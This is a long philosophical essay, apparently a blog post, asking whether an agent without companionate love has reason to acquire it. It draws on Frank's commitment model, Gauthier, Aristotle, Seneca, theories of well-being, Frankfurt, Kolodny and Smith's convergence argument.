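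The stone doesn't prove that refusing is right, since we may be biased about stones too. Bostrom and Ord also designed their test for ethical judgments about consequences, not for personal choices. In an experiment they describe, students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and about 90% declined to swap. Bostrom and Ord say the students may have grown fond of what they had, which needn't be irrational. A person's values are more like the mug than like a level of intelligence, because attachment is a large part of valuing something. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord thought.

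### Rule of reason or personal policy

There is a good argument that rational choice just means judging by one's present values. When Wentworth decides whether to press the button, he can only use his own values. If he pressed it for the sake of something he didn't care about, even indirectly, it would be hard to say why he had pressed it.

This argument proves less than it seems to, because present values can include an interest in changing. Someone who is curious about who they would become, as Paul suggests, or who thinks other people probably know better, could press the button and satisfy the rule. If every such attitude counts as a present value, almost any deliberate choice will pass, and the rule gives little guidance. It rules out pressing the button only for someone like Wentworth, who wants his current projects to succeed more than he wants to discover new ones.

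Philosophers also disagree about whether future desires should count in their own right. Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contrasts the view that we have most reason to do what best fulfils our present aims with the view that we have most reason to do what is best for us over our whole lives. In one of his examples, a young Russian socialist will inherit large estates and means to give the land to the peasants, but he expects his ideals to fade. He signs a document that will give the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise not to revoke it even if he later asks her to. This makes sense given his present aims. But if his whole life matters equally, his later wishes should count too, and he may spend many more years as a landowner than as a socialist.

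On the whole-life view, Wentworth has some reason to give weight to the 15 in the table, since he would spend decades as the man who was glad. But a view that counts future satisfaction regardless of its cause would also recommend the cube pill if the cube-maker were satisfied enough. To avoid this, its defenders have to say which new satisfactions are worth having, which they can't do just by adding up how satisfied a person would be.

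It seems most reasonable to treat the rule as a good default, not as a requirement of rationality. It protects people from heroin and from cubes, and they can apply it without first settling what is really valuable. But it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The boy who finds kissing disgusting at nine might apply it strictly and refuse to grow up. Most adults think he would be wrong, though they are judging by the values that growing up gave them.

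If the rule were a requirement, convergence would fail for anyone whose present values gave them no reason to love. Wentworth and a mother who loves her children could both apply it correctly, and he would refuse the feeling while she kept it. If the rule is only a policy, he can depart from it, but he still needs a reason. His readers could argue that love would help him get something he already wants, or that it is worth having regardless of what he wants.

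## Whether love is useful whatever one's goals

Someone who doesn't value love for its own sake might still choose it as a means to something else. If love were as generally useful as money, agents with very different goals would all have a reason to acquire it. Wentworth could then press the button for the sake of his research, and he would approve of that choice by his present values.

The economist Robert Frank gave this idea its best-known form. In *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (1987), he asked whether a self-interested person who could choose his own tastes would want a conscience, and argued that such a person could benefit from having one. Blushing may give away a lie, but someone known to blush when lying has an advantage whenever other people need someone they can trust. Frank applied similar reasoning to love in his book *Passions Within Reason* (1988).

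### The better offer

In *How the Mind Works*, Pinker (1997) retells Frank's argument. Nobody can meet every possible partner, so at some point it makes sense to settle down with the best person found so far. Someone better will probably turn up later, and a person who chose their partner by calculation will then leave for the same reason. Their partner can foresee this, and would be foolish to move house or have children with them.

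Romantic partners have the same problem as landlords and tenants. A tenant won't put up shelves if the landlord may evict her next month for someone who pays more, so both sign a lease that is expensive to break. Marriage laws work a little like a lease, but people needed to trust their partners long before those laws existed. Frank's solution is love. People don't decide to fall in love, so they can't decide to stop. And someone who fell for a particular person, rather than for a list of good qualities, has less reason to leave after meeting someone who has more of those qualities.

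This could help a person who cares nothing for love itself. Suppose Ruth would have to give up her job to live with Daniel. Each has a life worth 6 if they stay apart and 10 if they live together for good. But there is a 50% chance that Daniel will meet someone he prefers. If he then leaves, he gets 12, and Ruth, with no job and no partner, gets 0.

| Daniel | What Ruth does | Daniel gets | Ruth gets |
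|---|---|---|---|
| Calculates, and it shows | Keeps her job | 6 | 6 |
| Loves her, and it shows | Moves | 10 | 10 |
| Loves her, but seems cold | Keeps her job | 6 | 6 |
| Calculates, but seems loving | Moves | 11 on average | 5 on average |

If Daniel is calculating, he can promise Ruth that he will stay, and may mean it today, but he will leave if a better offer comes, because it would give him 12 instead of 10. Given that risk, moving would be worth an average of 5 to Ruth, less than keeping her job, so she doesn't move and Daniel gets 6. If he loves her and she can see it, she moves and he gets 10. He does better because he has given up his chance of getting 12. These figures include only what he wanted anyway, not any joy in loving her.

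The example assumes that Daniel wants to live with somebody. Wentworth thinks his long relationship was bad overall, so for him the 10 might be a 5, and becoming a more credible partner would only help him get something he doesn't want. The argument would apply better to him if he needed a business partner or a long-term collaborator.

It also isn't clear which kind of love makes a commitment credible. Pinker's signs that a lover isn't faking are a racing heart, sleeplessness and loss of appetite. These are signs of passionate love, and Wentworth already gets crushes. But a crush usually fades, and Ruth needs to know whether Daniel will still be with her in ten years. Companionate love is more likely to make him stay, but it is much harder for her to detect.

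### How well people read each other

A calculating Daniel who can pass as loving does best of all. If Ruth sees through his act with probability *d*, pretending is worth 11 − 5*d* to him. Really loving her is worth 10, so pretending is worse when *d* is above 20%. This assumes that she never mistakes real love for an act.

Pinker guesses that natural selection tied emotions to bodily reactions we can't control, such as blushing, sweating and trembling, so that other people could trust that the emotions were real. He calls the theory unproven. Collins (2012), in *Robert Frank's Passions Within Reason*, doubts that feelings are so hard to fake, since many psychopaths seem trustworthy. He suggests that cheats may fail mainly because people find them out and remember. If so, reputation explains much of what Frank attributed to feeling.

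The philosopher David Gauthier had made a related argument about dispositions in general in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He compared a "straightforward maximizer", who cheats whenever it would gain by doing so, with a "constrained maximizer", who cooperates with anyone it expects to cooperate in return, even when it could gain by cheating. Gauthier assumed that people are translucent, meaning that others can read their dispositions better than by guessing, though not perfectly.

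Say that cheating a cooperator is worth 1, cooperating together 2/3, not cooperating 1/3, and losing out to a cheat 0. Let *p* be the chance that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and cooperate. Let *q* be the chance that one of them takes a cheat for a cooperator and loses out. If *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population, their disposition pays better on average when

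*p*/*q* > (1 + *r*)/*r*.

*p* must be more than three times *q* if half the population is constrained, and more than eleven times *q* if only a tenth is. The same disposition can therefore be useful in one population and a handicap in another.

Collins describes something similar in Frank's model. If everyone is honest, people stop watching for cheats, so cheats thrive. If nearly everyone cheats, the few honest people gain by seeking one another out. The population can settle at a mixture of the two. In a stable mixture, neither honest people nor cheats do better, so a self-interested newcomer would have no reason to choose honesty. This is a problem for the view that self-interest leads every agent to love.

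Gauthier's agents need a settled policy that others can detect, but they don't need to feel anything. Critics ask why an agent would stick to its policy when it could gain by cheating. Gauthier replies that it is rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to adopt, but this has not convinced many of them. Frank avoids the problem because a strong feeling can keep a person from cheating whether or not it is rational to obey the feeling.

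*Emotions as strategic signals* (2004) narrows Frank's claim, concluding that emotions can act as commitment devices in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas. In an assurance game, each person prefers to cooperate as long as the other does. In a prisoner's dilemma, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. On this view, love could reassure two people who both want to stay, but it couldn't make two people cooperate if each would rather cheat.

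### What happens to love when the alternatives are good

In *The function of love*, Gelbart, Walter and colleagues (2025) tested Frank's model in five studies. They reasoned that if love protects a couple from tempting alternatives, it shouldn't weaken when the alternatives are tempting. For each person, they estimated the share of potential partners who would suit that person less well than their current partner.

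In three American samples of 191, 522 and 166 couples, people whose partners compared well with the alternatives reported more love. Couples in the third sample answered twice, a year apart, and love tended to fall when the partner compared less well than before. The pattern also appeared among 8,805 people in 44 countries, though it was much weaker in Malaysia than in Russia.

Gelbart and colleagues think love instead works by discouraging rivals from pursuing the person who shows it. One of their examples is a man who proposed in public at the 2024 Olympics, with a ring from a company that sells each customer only one in a lifetime. In their last study, 253 single people rated acts such as writing someone a song. Their interest in pursuing a person who did the act for somebody else dropped by about a point for each extra point of love the act conveyed on a seven-point scale.

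The results count against the idea that love is unaffected by other potential partners, but Frank's model doesn't require it to be completely unaffected. Ruth would move if the chance of Daniel's leaving were below 40%, and love that weakened a little when an attractive neighbour arrived could still keep the chance that low. The couples in the three samples had also typically been together for 13 to 40 years, and Gelbart and colleagues grant that love might suppress interest in other people early in a relationship.

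If their account is right, it weakens the case for the button. A public proposal binds a man because it is costly and everyone has seen it. He could make one because he had decided to stay, whatever he felt.

### Parties, teams and the evolved brain

A commenter on *But You'd Like To Feel Companionate Love, Right? … Right?* compared love with alcohol. Guests at a party relax when they all know everyone is drinking, because nobody is alone in lowering their guard. Similarly, when two people know they love each other, each can expect the other to overlook faults and act in good faith, so they form alliances more easily. The commenter thought this explains why people care so much whether somebody really loves them, since it is unpleasant to be drunk among people one doesn't trust. Wentworth might therefore want a temporary dose of oxytocin to help him achieve his other goals, if he could find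 one that worked.

But a guest who drinks ginger ale from a wine glass gets most of the benefit of everyone else's good mood. Similarly, Wentworth's companions may have a strong reason to want him to feel love, but his own reason is weaker unless they can tell whether he feels it or only acts as if he does.

Another commenter guessed that organisations are stronger when many of their members value their relationships for their own sake. Those members would trust one another more, so the organisation could manage with flatter hierarchies and fewer secrets, and would have less reason to fear that important people might leave in an uncoordinated way when things got difficult. The commenter cited no study, and added that the best mix may well include several people to whom work is everything. Wentworth could be one of those people, and enjoy the calm of an office full of friends without being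 fond of anyone in it.

The same commenter warned that extra ambition can turn out badly in someone who lacks prosocial feelings to restrain it. That is a good reason for the rest of us to hope that ambitious people feel love. It is also a reason for Wentworth to want to feel love, if he worries about what he might do without it.

The argument that Wentworth's brain evolved to work with oxytocin doesn't depend on other people. It makes supplying what is missing a sensible first guess. One reader replied that Wentworth might prefer to change many other things about himself instead. And if his brain has compensated, as the voles' brains apparently did, supplying it now might disrupt an arrangement that works. Even if the guess is right, it applies only to creatures with our evolutionary history, so it gives an agent whose mind never had a place for love no reason to want it.

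### Living longer

Staying alive helps people pursue almost any goal, so a link between love and survival would give nearly every human a reason to want love. *Social Relationships and Mortality Risk* (Holt-Lunstad, Smith and Layton, 2010) combined 148 studies of 308,849 people, followed for 7.5 years on average. People with stronger social relationships had 50% higher odds of surviving. The difference was 91% for measures that combined several kinds of involvement with others, and 19% for living with someone rather than alone.

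Fan Wang and colleagues (2023) pooled 90 studies of about 2.2 million people. Socially isolated people had a 32% higher risk of dying during the studies than people who weren't isolated, and people who felt lonely had a 14% higher risk than those who didn't.

The studies recorded how many people someone saw, what support they had and whether they felt lonely, but not whether they felt companionate love. Part of the link with health probably exists because illness makes it harder to see friends. A person can also have company without affection. If a man belongs to a walking club, the other members will notice when he fails to turn up, even if he wouldn't much miss them. Affection may still help him indirectly, since people who are fond of their friends are more likely to keep them for forty years. If Wentworth wants the health benefits, the evidence gives him a reason to see people regularly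 and a weaker reason to press the button.

### Doing love's work without love

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, the essay that accompanies If Anyone Builds It, contains a general reply to arguments from usefulness. People investigate things because they are curious, but an agent without curiosity could instead estimate what a piece of information is likely to be worth. Suppose an odd patch of ground has one chance in a thousand of hiding treasure worth 5,000, and digging costs 2. The expected gain of 5 exceeds the cost, so the agent should dig even if it doesn't enjoy digging. It could also learn from past surprises which oddities tend to be worth investigating. Similarly, a chess player can protect pawns without being attached to them. The essay applies the reply to artificial minds, and extends it to honour, filial responsibility and friendship in a single sentence.

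Calculation can replace curiosity more easily than it can replace love between friends. An agent can estimate the worth of information without having to convince anyone else of anything. Ruth refuses to move because Daniel calculates, so calculating more accurately won't help him. A substitute for love has to bind him in a way she can see.

A contract could do this. With a penalty of 3 for leaving, Daniel would get 9 by going and 10 by staying, so he would stay. But a contract covers only what a court can check, such as whether he leaves, and not whether he listens to her at dinner. If life with a bored and resentful Daniel were worth only 5 to Ruth, she would turn him down even with a contract.

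Friends and neighbours notice things that courts ignore, so reputation can fill part of the gap. Collins points out that people adjust their honesty to the chance of getting caught, and he thinks Frank underrates this sort of calculation. But reputation fails when nobody is watching. A man whose wife has advanced dementia could neglect her in small ways for years without anyone finding out, and Ruth may care a good deal about how Daniel would behave in that situation. Reputation also does little to restrain impatient people, because the damage comes later than the temptation. In Frank's account, feelings such as guilt are especially useful to such people because they make cheating unpleasant at once. A more patient agent would need these feelings less.

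The most complete substitute for love would be intentions that other people could read directly. If Ruth could inspect Daniel's decision rule and see that he would stay whatever offers came, she would have at least as much security as love could give her. Humans can't do this, so they judge from faces, habits and past behaviour, where Wentworth's ten years in one relationship count in his favour. Artificial minds might be able to show one another their decision rules, and they would then have little need of love as a bond.

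Ruth may want Daniel to love her, and not only to stay and treat her well. If she won't move unless he loves her, no substitute for love will get her to move. But this depends on what Ruth wants, and a partner who wanted only reliability would not require love.

### When love stops being useful

Love is therefore a good means for an agent who deals with humans, wants something from them that requires lasting trust, has feelings they can see, and lives where contracts and gossip often fail to deter betrayal. Most people are in that position for most of their lives. The exceptions include hermits, traders who deal only with strangers under strict laws, and perhaps people whose affection never shows in their face or voice.

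People also give up a means once they stop needing it. A woman who keeps a car only for her commute will sell it when her office moves next door. If Daniel treated his love the same way, he would give it up when the better offer came, and Ruth, knowing this, would never have moved. So he can't get the benefit in Frank's model while he sees love as a tool. He has to want her company for its own sake, and to go on wanting it when it no longer benefits him.

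Daniel could knowingly accept a new terminal value for instrumental reasons, like the woman who takes the exercise pill for her health. His love could then outlast those reasons. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* suggests that an AI with a built-in drive to explore might replace the drive with a more efficient calculation, unless it preferred to explore in an emotional way. If Daniel loved Ruth, he would have that kind of preference. He would refuse a pill that turned his love back into a policy, even if she were too ill to do anything for him.

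This route can lead an agent to love only in the right circumstances. Two people could start with the same goals, reason equally well, and end up with different terminal values because only one of them needed a partner at thirty. Wentworth would also have to decide in advance whether the bargain was worth it, because if love later stopped being useful to him, he probably wouldn't want to give it up.

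## Whether love has a value that everyone has reason to recognise

If love were only a means, people who had no use for it would have no reason to want it. But most of the readers who urged Wentworth to press the button seem to believe that love is good and that he is missing it, whatever he wants. They might mean that love makes any life go better for the person living it, or that other people have a value that someone without love fails to notice or respond to properly.

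### The happy person's need for friends

In Book 8 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle claims that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good. His reasons are mostly practical. The rich need somebody to be generous to, the poor need somewhere to turn, and friends keep the young from mistakes and look after the old. Wentworth could accept nearly all of this, because these are reasons to have company and help, while the button would give him a feeling. Aristotle's word for friendship, *philia*, is also broader than companionate love. In *Loving Gracie*, a dissertation about love between people and animals, Hogg-Blake (2022) notes that *philia* covers fellow citizens as well as friends and family.

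In the ninth book Aristotle takes a harder case, a person who is already happy and seems to lack nothing. Some people held that such a person has no need of friends. Aristotle thinks they had useful friends in mind, and agrees that a happy person can do without those. But happiness is an activity, he argues, and it is hard to keep any activity going alone. We can also observe our friends' good actions better than our own. His most ambitious argument runs roughly like this:

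1. For a human being, to live is mainly to perceive and to think.
2. Life is good for a good person, who therefore takes pleasure in being aware of it.
3. A friend is "another self", so a good person stands to a friend's life much as they stand to their own.
4. A friend's life is therefore desirable to them almost as their own is, and they need to be aware of it too.
5. They become aware of it by spending their days together and sharing conversation and thought.
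6. Happy people must have what is desirable for them, or they would lack something. So they need friends.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. That step is plausible for a woman who is as relieved by her oldest friend's recovery from cancer as she would be by her own, but it is false of someone who doesn't feel that way about anybody. The argument therefore explains what friends are worth to people who already love them, but it doesn't give someone who lacks the capacity for love a reason to acquire it. The simpler arguments do apply to Wentworth, but good colleagues might be enough to provide the benefits they describe, since colleagues could keep him working and he could admire what they did.

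Plato's *Lysis*, which W.R.M. Lamb translated in 1925, contains an older argument to the contrary. Socrates reasons that good people are sufficient for themselves, in so far as they are good. Someone who is sufficient needs nothing, so they cherish nothing, and therefore don't love. It follows that good people can't be friends. If this argument were sound, love would be a sign of incompleteness, and an agent that lacked nothing wouldn't want it.

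Socrates takes the conclusion as a sign that the discussion has gone wrong. Lamb points out in a note that Socrates shifts from a limited sense of "sufficient" to an unlimited one. A rich man doesn't need to borrow money, but he may still need a dentist. The step from not needing something to not cherishing it is also doubtful, since people cherish the view from a particular hill though nobody needs it.

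In the ninth letter of *Seneca's Moral Epistles 1-65*, Seneca accepts that the Stoic sage needs nobody but denies that this makes friendship pointless. The sage can live happily without friends but would rather have them, just as he would rather keep both hands, though he would be content with one. He wants a friend so that he can sit by the friend's sickbed, not so that somebody will sit by his. If he were stranded alone, he would retire into his own thoughts, as Jupiter does when the world dissolves.

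This sage may not feel companionate love. Seneca says the sage may love his friends dearly but can replace a lost one, as the sculptor Phidias could carve another statue. Most people who have lost a close friend would find that chilling. In a later letter, *On the Fellowship of Wise Men*, Seneca gives friends a larger role, saying the wise man needs others of his own kind to maintain his mental standard. But people can help each other maintain that standard without being fond of each other.

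Seneca says the sage wants friends because nature draws human beings together, in the way that other things attract us for their own sake. This describes most people fairly well, but it gives someone who doesn't feel the attraction no reason to want friends.

### Love on a list of goods

A philosopher could skip these arguments and hold that friendship and love are simply good for people. In *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Fanciullo sorts theories of well-being into three main kinds. Hedonists think a life goes well if it contains enjoyment, and desire theorists think it does if people get what they want. Objective-list theorists think certain things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for a person in themselves. A hedonist could recommend the button to Wentworth only for the enjoyment, and a desire theorist only for the desires it would satisfy, but an objective-list theorist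 could hold that love itself would make his life better.

A common way to support such a list is to compare lives that feel the same. Suppose a woman's friends secretly despise her but hide it so well that she never finds out. Her evenings are as pleasant as those of a woman whose friends are sincere, yet most people think her life is worse. If they are right, enjoyment isn't all that matters. However, she does love her friends, and lacks only their love for her. The example suggests that it is good to be loved, and Wentworth could be loved without pressing anything. It shows much less about whether it is good to love.

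A list also gives him only one reason among several, since most lists include achievement and knowledge too. If love meant achieving less, a list theorist would have to weigh the two goods before advising him, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### A good that leaves a person cold

Peter Railton, who proposed the ideal adviser, also gave the standard objection to lists of this kind. He wrote in 1986 that what is good for a person must have some connection with what that person would find attractive, at least if they were rational and aware. To suppose otherwise would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Fanciullo illustrates this with Ann, whose job is tedious, whose family manipulates her, and whose religion only shames her. Nobody should insist that these things are good for her anyway.

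Philosophers disagree about what sort of connection Railton's point requires. Fanciullo uses the name "Resonance Constraint" for Dale Dorsey's version, on which a thing is good for a person only if that person values it in the right way. On this version, companionate love isn't good for Wentworth as he is now. It might still be good for him if he would value it when rational and aware, but then whether it is good for him depends on the same idealised judge as in full-information theories.

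Fanciullo finds the Resonance Constraint too strong. Babies and dogs don't seem able to value anything, in the sense philosophers intend, but health is good for a baby. He also imagines someone who spends a lifetime eating, dancing and reading with great enjoyment but doesn't value enjoyment. That life is surely better than one spent staring at a wall. He instead proposes an Engagement Constraint, under which a thing is intrinsically good for someone only if having it involves some positive feeling on their part. A person who has had years of joy and affection from friends, but doesn't value friendship, may still have benefited from it.

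The choice between these constraints matters for the button. Companionate love is a positive feeling, so if Wentworth came to love somebody, he would meet Fanciullo's condition. On that view, he can't dismiss love as a possible good for him just because the thought of it doesn't appeal to him now. But he might be right that a friendship in which he felt no pleasure or warmth would not be good for him in itself.

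Fanciullo's constraint only rules things out, though, so meeting it doesn't show that something belongs on the list of goods. Heroin easily meets it, and a lifelong bond with a stone would too. A list theorist still has to explain why love belongs on the list and a bond with a stone doesn't.

Alwood (2023), in *Alienation, Resonance, and Experience in Theories of Well-Being*, argues that every theory has to allow that people can be alienated from their own well-being, and that believers in objective goods can accept a resonance constraint of their own. If so, Railton's objection is a problem for list theorists who claim that love would be good for someone even if nothing about it could ever appeal to them, but not for list theories in general.

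### Who writes the list

Philosophers base lists of goods on their own sense of what makes a life go well, which may be a poor guide to lives unlike theirs. Rodogno, Krause-Jensen and Ashcroft (2016), in *'Autism and the good life'*, raise this problem as parents of autistic children. Many parents hope that a child will have an interesting job, good friends, a loving partner and grandchildren. A parent ought to know whether that future would be good for their child before spending years training the child out of rocking or hand-flapping for its sake.

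Rodogno and colleagues think we can't use current theories to determine whether everyone has reason to recognise love's value. Philosophers begin with ordinary convictions about good lives, sort these into general goods such as achievement and deep personal relations, and then look for what the goods have in common. Because they rarely include autistic people's convictions, the resulting theories don't reflect them.

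None of this implies that autistic people don't love. Rodogno and colleagues quote Jim Sinclair, an autistic autism-rights activist, who tells parents that a child who doesn't respond as they expect may still be able to relate to them. The parents have assumed a system of signals that the child doesn't share. In a study of autistic children aged 9 to 11 in mainstream schools, Calder and colleagues found that none was completely isolated, though some of their classmates were. The autistic children rated their best friendships lower than other children did for help and closeness, but just as high for companionship, such as spending free time together. If a list theorist defines friendship by closeness, these children count as having less of it, though they may instead have a somewhat different good.

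Rodogno and colleagues prefer to start from how people actually fare, and they treat happiness and unhappiness as the main evidence of this. By these they mean lasting moods, such as calm or anxiety, more than passing pleasures. These moods respond to how a person's attachments are going, and people can be attached to a career, an ideal or a hobby as well as to other people. A basketball player devoted to the game fares badly when an injury ends her career, even if her marriage is fine.

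Applying this method to Wentworth would mean looking at his moods and asking what they respond to. Other people could do this too. Rodogno and colleagues cite figures suggesting that about 10% of people, and 40–65% of autistic people, have trouble identifying their own emotions, and they point out that acquaintances can often see a person's anxiety or depression. If the people around Wentworth thought he was flourishing, that would count against the view that he needs love to live well.

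Contentment would be only limited evidence of how well off a person is, because moods reflect how his existing attachments are going. A contented man who has never loved anybody may find that all his attachments are going well and still be better off with one more. Rodogno and colleagues accept that happiness can mislead, and recommend that people try out different ways of living. The button would let Wentworth do this only if he could undo its effect.

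### A good for humans

One reply is that Wentworth is a human being and that love is part of a good human life, however he feels. Rodogno and colleagues find a similar view in the philosopher Dan Russell, who is asking what happiness is for humans. Russell allows that someone who can't love others might have a life as fulfilling as their own make-up permits, but adds that it's "no life one would wish on a friend".

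This gives human nature a lot of authority. Jealousy and the urge to hold a grudge are about as common in our species as affection is, and nobody thinks a man is missing out because he can't hold a grudge. So Russell's view needs a way to pick out the parts of human nature that are worth having. If love belongs in a good human life because it is valuable, we still have to ask what that value is.

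Even if the appeal to human nature succeeded, it would establish convergence only among humans. Adult octopuses live mostly alone, and a mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch. If octopuses became as clever as we are, one might have an excellent life of exploring and solving problems, and it would have no reason to want companionate love under a theory that measures each creature by the life of its kind. By the same theory, the creatures who bond with stones would be right to keep their stones. Love would then be a contingent value in the strict sense, because agents would have reason to want it only if they belonged to a species like ours.

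### What love might see

A more promising thought is that the value is in the people we love. Anyone who can't see red is missing something about tomatoes, whatever their desires or species. If love is a way of perceiving that value in people, someone without love may be missing something just as real.

A good test is to ask what a son is missing if he visits his mother in her care home every Sunday and sees what is good about her, but feels no warmth. He knows she was brave when his father left, he can tell you which of her jokes are funny, and he thinks her life matters as much as anybody's.

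If love is a response to good qualities, the son may be missing nothing, because he admires his mother's courage and admiration seems to be the fitting response to courage. In *(The varieties of) love in contemporary Anglophone philosophy*, Bagley reports a related puzzle from Thomas Hurka, who himself thinks such qualities are reasons for love. Intelligence or virtue is clearly a reason to admire someone, but it is much less clear why it should be a reason to want their company, or to want them to be happy, for its own sake. Bagley considers a lover who knows exactly how to treat you when you're in a bad mood, and remarks that the same knowledge is valuable in a valet.

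In an essay of 1959, Iris Murdoch described love as the difficult realisation that something other than oneself is real, an account that doesn't depend on a list of qualities. Her best-known example, in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970), is a woman who thinks her son has married beneath him and finds her daughter-in-law noisy and childish. The woman behaves perfectly towards her throughout, but suspects that she herself is snobbish and jealous, so she makes herself look again and comes to see the younger woman as cheerful and fresh.

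On Murdoch's view, being polite and dutiful isn't enough, and everyone has reason to look at other people justly and patiently. That comes close to requiring love. But the son may already meet this requirement without feeling any warmth. If he looks at his mother carefully and without resentment, and sees her as she is, Murdoch might well say that he loves her. To show that he needs warmth as well, someone would have to name something about her that he gets wrong without it. Perhaps he doesn't notice that the new ward frightens her, and a fonder son would. But fondness can also distort judgment, as Bagley illustrates with parents at school recitals, who are not expert judges of the performances.

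J. David Velleman agrees that love responds to a real value, and thinks every person has it. Bagley explains that Velleman means humanity in Immanuel Kant's sense, the capacity for reason and morality that makes a person an end in themselves. Velleman thinks that when we love someone, this value affects us so strongly that we drop our emotional defences against them. Kieran Setiya has a similar view, but he thinks the value is literally being human.

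Any rational agent, including the clever octopus, could in principle appreciate a value like this. But Velleman and Setiya both hold, with good reason, that it permits love without requiring it. If every person's humanity demanded love, we would be at fault for loving our friends but not the bus driver. Velleman thinks that the same value does require respect. The son respects his mother, so on this account he makes no mistake. He is like someone who can see that a piece of music is great but isn't moved by it. He misses an experience, perhaps a very good one, but he doesn't overlook any fact about her.

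Hogg-Blake objects that views of this sort leave out infants, some people with severe cognitive disabilities, and her dog Gracie, none of whom can reflect on and evaluate themselves. She argues that we love somebody as a centre of experience who can strive, suffer and connect with others. For her, love combines a felt need to be with a particular individual and care for them for their own sake. The son has the care but not the need, so on her account he doesn't love his mother. She ties this love to a history of living together. Such a history explains why someone came to love, but it doesn't show that everyone should.

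### Love without a reason

Harry Frankfurt thinks our children are important to us because we love them, not that we love them because we have noticed how valuable they are. He observes that someone who wants to help the sick will be satisfied with helping any sick person, but a father can't accept another child in place of his own. Any quality that gave him a reason to love his son could also belong to another boy, so Frankfurt concludes that love neither has nor needs reasons.

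On this account the dutiful son has overlooked nothing, because his mother has no special importance until someone loves her. Love is merely intelligible, meaning that we can understand both a person who loves and one who doesn't. The son isn't required to love her and doesn't need permission to. Frankfurt also treats love as a matter of the will more than of feeling. If the son can't help wanting his mother to do well, for her own sake rather than out of duty, he may love her in Frankfurt's sense without feeling companionate love at all.

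Bagley finds it hard to believe in love without reasons. He borrows Troy Jollimore's example of a man who is devoted to a 1959 Mickey Mantle baseball card in just the way Frankfurt describes. Either the man believes something false about the card's value, or he sees no value in it, in which case his devotion looks more like compulsion than love. If Bagley is right, love has to be a response to something worth loving. That would explain what is wrong with the stone, but it wouldn't make love compulsory, since the son could agree that his mother is worth loving and still not love her.

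Frankfurt does believe that people need to love something. Without love, he argues, nothing would matter to us for its own sake, and we would be profoundly bored. Someone could take this as an argument for the button, but Frankfurt counts devotion to an ideal or a tradition as love, so a person could meet the need without being fond of anybody.

*A Tripartite Theory of Love* (Shpall, 2018) makes the same point with a character based on Proust. Marcel gives up Parisian society, shuts himself in and devotes the rest of his life to writing a book. Shpall defines love as devotion that makes a person vulnerable and expresses liking, and he thinks Marcel loves his book as truly as a mother loves her daughter. He also thinks love is what most reliably makes a life seem meaningful, and observes that it crowds out commitment to other things. Wentworth makes that complaint about companionate love,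 but it applies equally to the ambitions Wentworth wants to protect. If Shpall is right, Wentworth may already love his work, and the button would give him another love that competes with it.

John Stuart Mill's experience is some evidence that devotion to projects isn't always enough. He spent his youth on plans to reform society, then realised that their success wouldn't make him happy. Shpall quotes Mill, who thought he would have escaped his youthful depression if he had loved anyone enough to need to confide in them. This is only Mill's guess about his own depression, so although it gives Wentworth a reason to watch his mood, it is weak evidence that every reflective agent needs a friend.

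### Valuing a relationship

Niko Kolodny's account offers the best prospect of showing that love is required. He thinks that loving someone means treating one's relationship with them as a source of reasons to favour them and to be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to them. This answers Frankfurt's worry about substitutes, since a man has reason to love his own children simply because they are his.

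Kolodny asks you to imagine waking up to find that your child or closest friend means nothing to you, though neither of you has changed or done anything wrong. You would be alarmed, and Kolodny thinks you would be right, because your indifference would be as inappropriate as feeling no fear of something plainly dangerous. Bagley says that Setiya concedes the point, admitting that relationships may provide reasons for love beyond a person's humanity.

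Kolodny's example is about someone who stops loving. The depressed father fits it, as does the woman whose husband's jokes no longer warm her. The son is different because he has never felt warmth. He does half of what Kolodny describes, because he favours his mother over other people's mothers. But he isn't vulnerable to her, and when she dies he will arrange the funeral well and sleep normally. If the relationship itself is the reason for love, as Kolodny holds, then the son has always had that reason and failed to respond to it, so his lack of feeling is inappropriate too.

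This is a stronger result than Velleman's, but it applies to fewer agents. An agent with no parents, partner or friends has no relationship that calls for love, and Kolodny gives it no obvious reason to start one. He thinks that caring about someone for their own sake is irrational without a relationship. Bagley finds that plausible, but doubts that love always involves such concern, because unrequited love can lack it and still be more than attraction. Bagley also thinks that in many close relationships we want people to value us for what we are like, and to value the relationship for that reason. Whoever is right, an agent without such relationships could reason perfectly and never come to love anyone.

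### From a fitting feeling to a reason to acquire it

Even if Kolodny is right about the son, it doesn't follow that the son should press the button. A feeling can be fitting without giving someone who can't feel it much reason to gain the capacity. A good joke deserves a laugh, and a man with no sense of humour fails to respond to something about the joke. He might like to have a sense of humour, but nobody thinks he is obliged to get one, especially if getting it might change his whole character.

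Love may be a more serious matter than jokes because it is directed at another person. Kate Abramson and Adam Leite compare it with gratitude, as an appropriate response to good traits that a person has shown in their conduct. A mother who brought up her son alone may have earned more from him than small gifts. If she longs for him to be fond of her, he has a reason to want to be, for her sake. He can recognise that reason without feeling any warmth, since he already cares about her wellbeing.

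I think this is the best of the arguments for the button that rest on love's value. It doesn't require anyone to believe that a life without love is bad, or rely on the approval of people who already love. But the strength of the reason depends on the people concerned. The mother might be happy as she is, or horrified to learn that her son had risked his life's work so that he could miss her between Sundays.

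## Whether fully rational agents would agree about love

The son in the care home has a reason to want to love his mother because he already cares about her. A bolder claim is that anyone who reasoned well enough would come to want love, whatever they cared about at the start. Philosophers have defended similar claims about morality in metaethics, which studies what values are and whether anything makes them correct. None of the best-known arguments is about companionate love, so applying them to Wentworth takes some work.

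### The same desires for everyone

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith argues that a person has a reason to do something if a fully rational version of that person would want them to do it. This fully rational version resembles Railton's ideal adviser, but Smith adds that all such advisers would give the same advice. A fully rational person has no relevant false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and has made their desires fit together. Smith thinks this kind of reasoning can add and remove desires. For example, someone who wants to help her brother, her neighbour and a colleague when they are ill may notice the pattern and come to want to help sick people in general.

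His argument runs roughly like this:

1. A person has a reason to do something only if they would want themselves to do it if they were fully rational.
2. A reason for one person is a reason for anyone in the same circumstances.
3. So there are reasons only if all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances.
4. There are reasons.
5. Therefore all fully rational people would share these desires.

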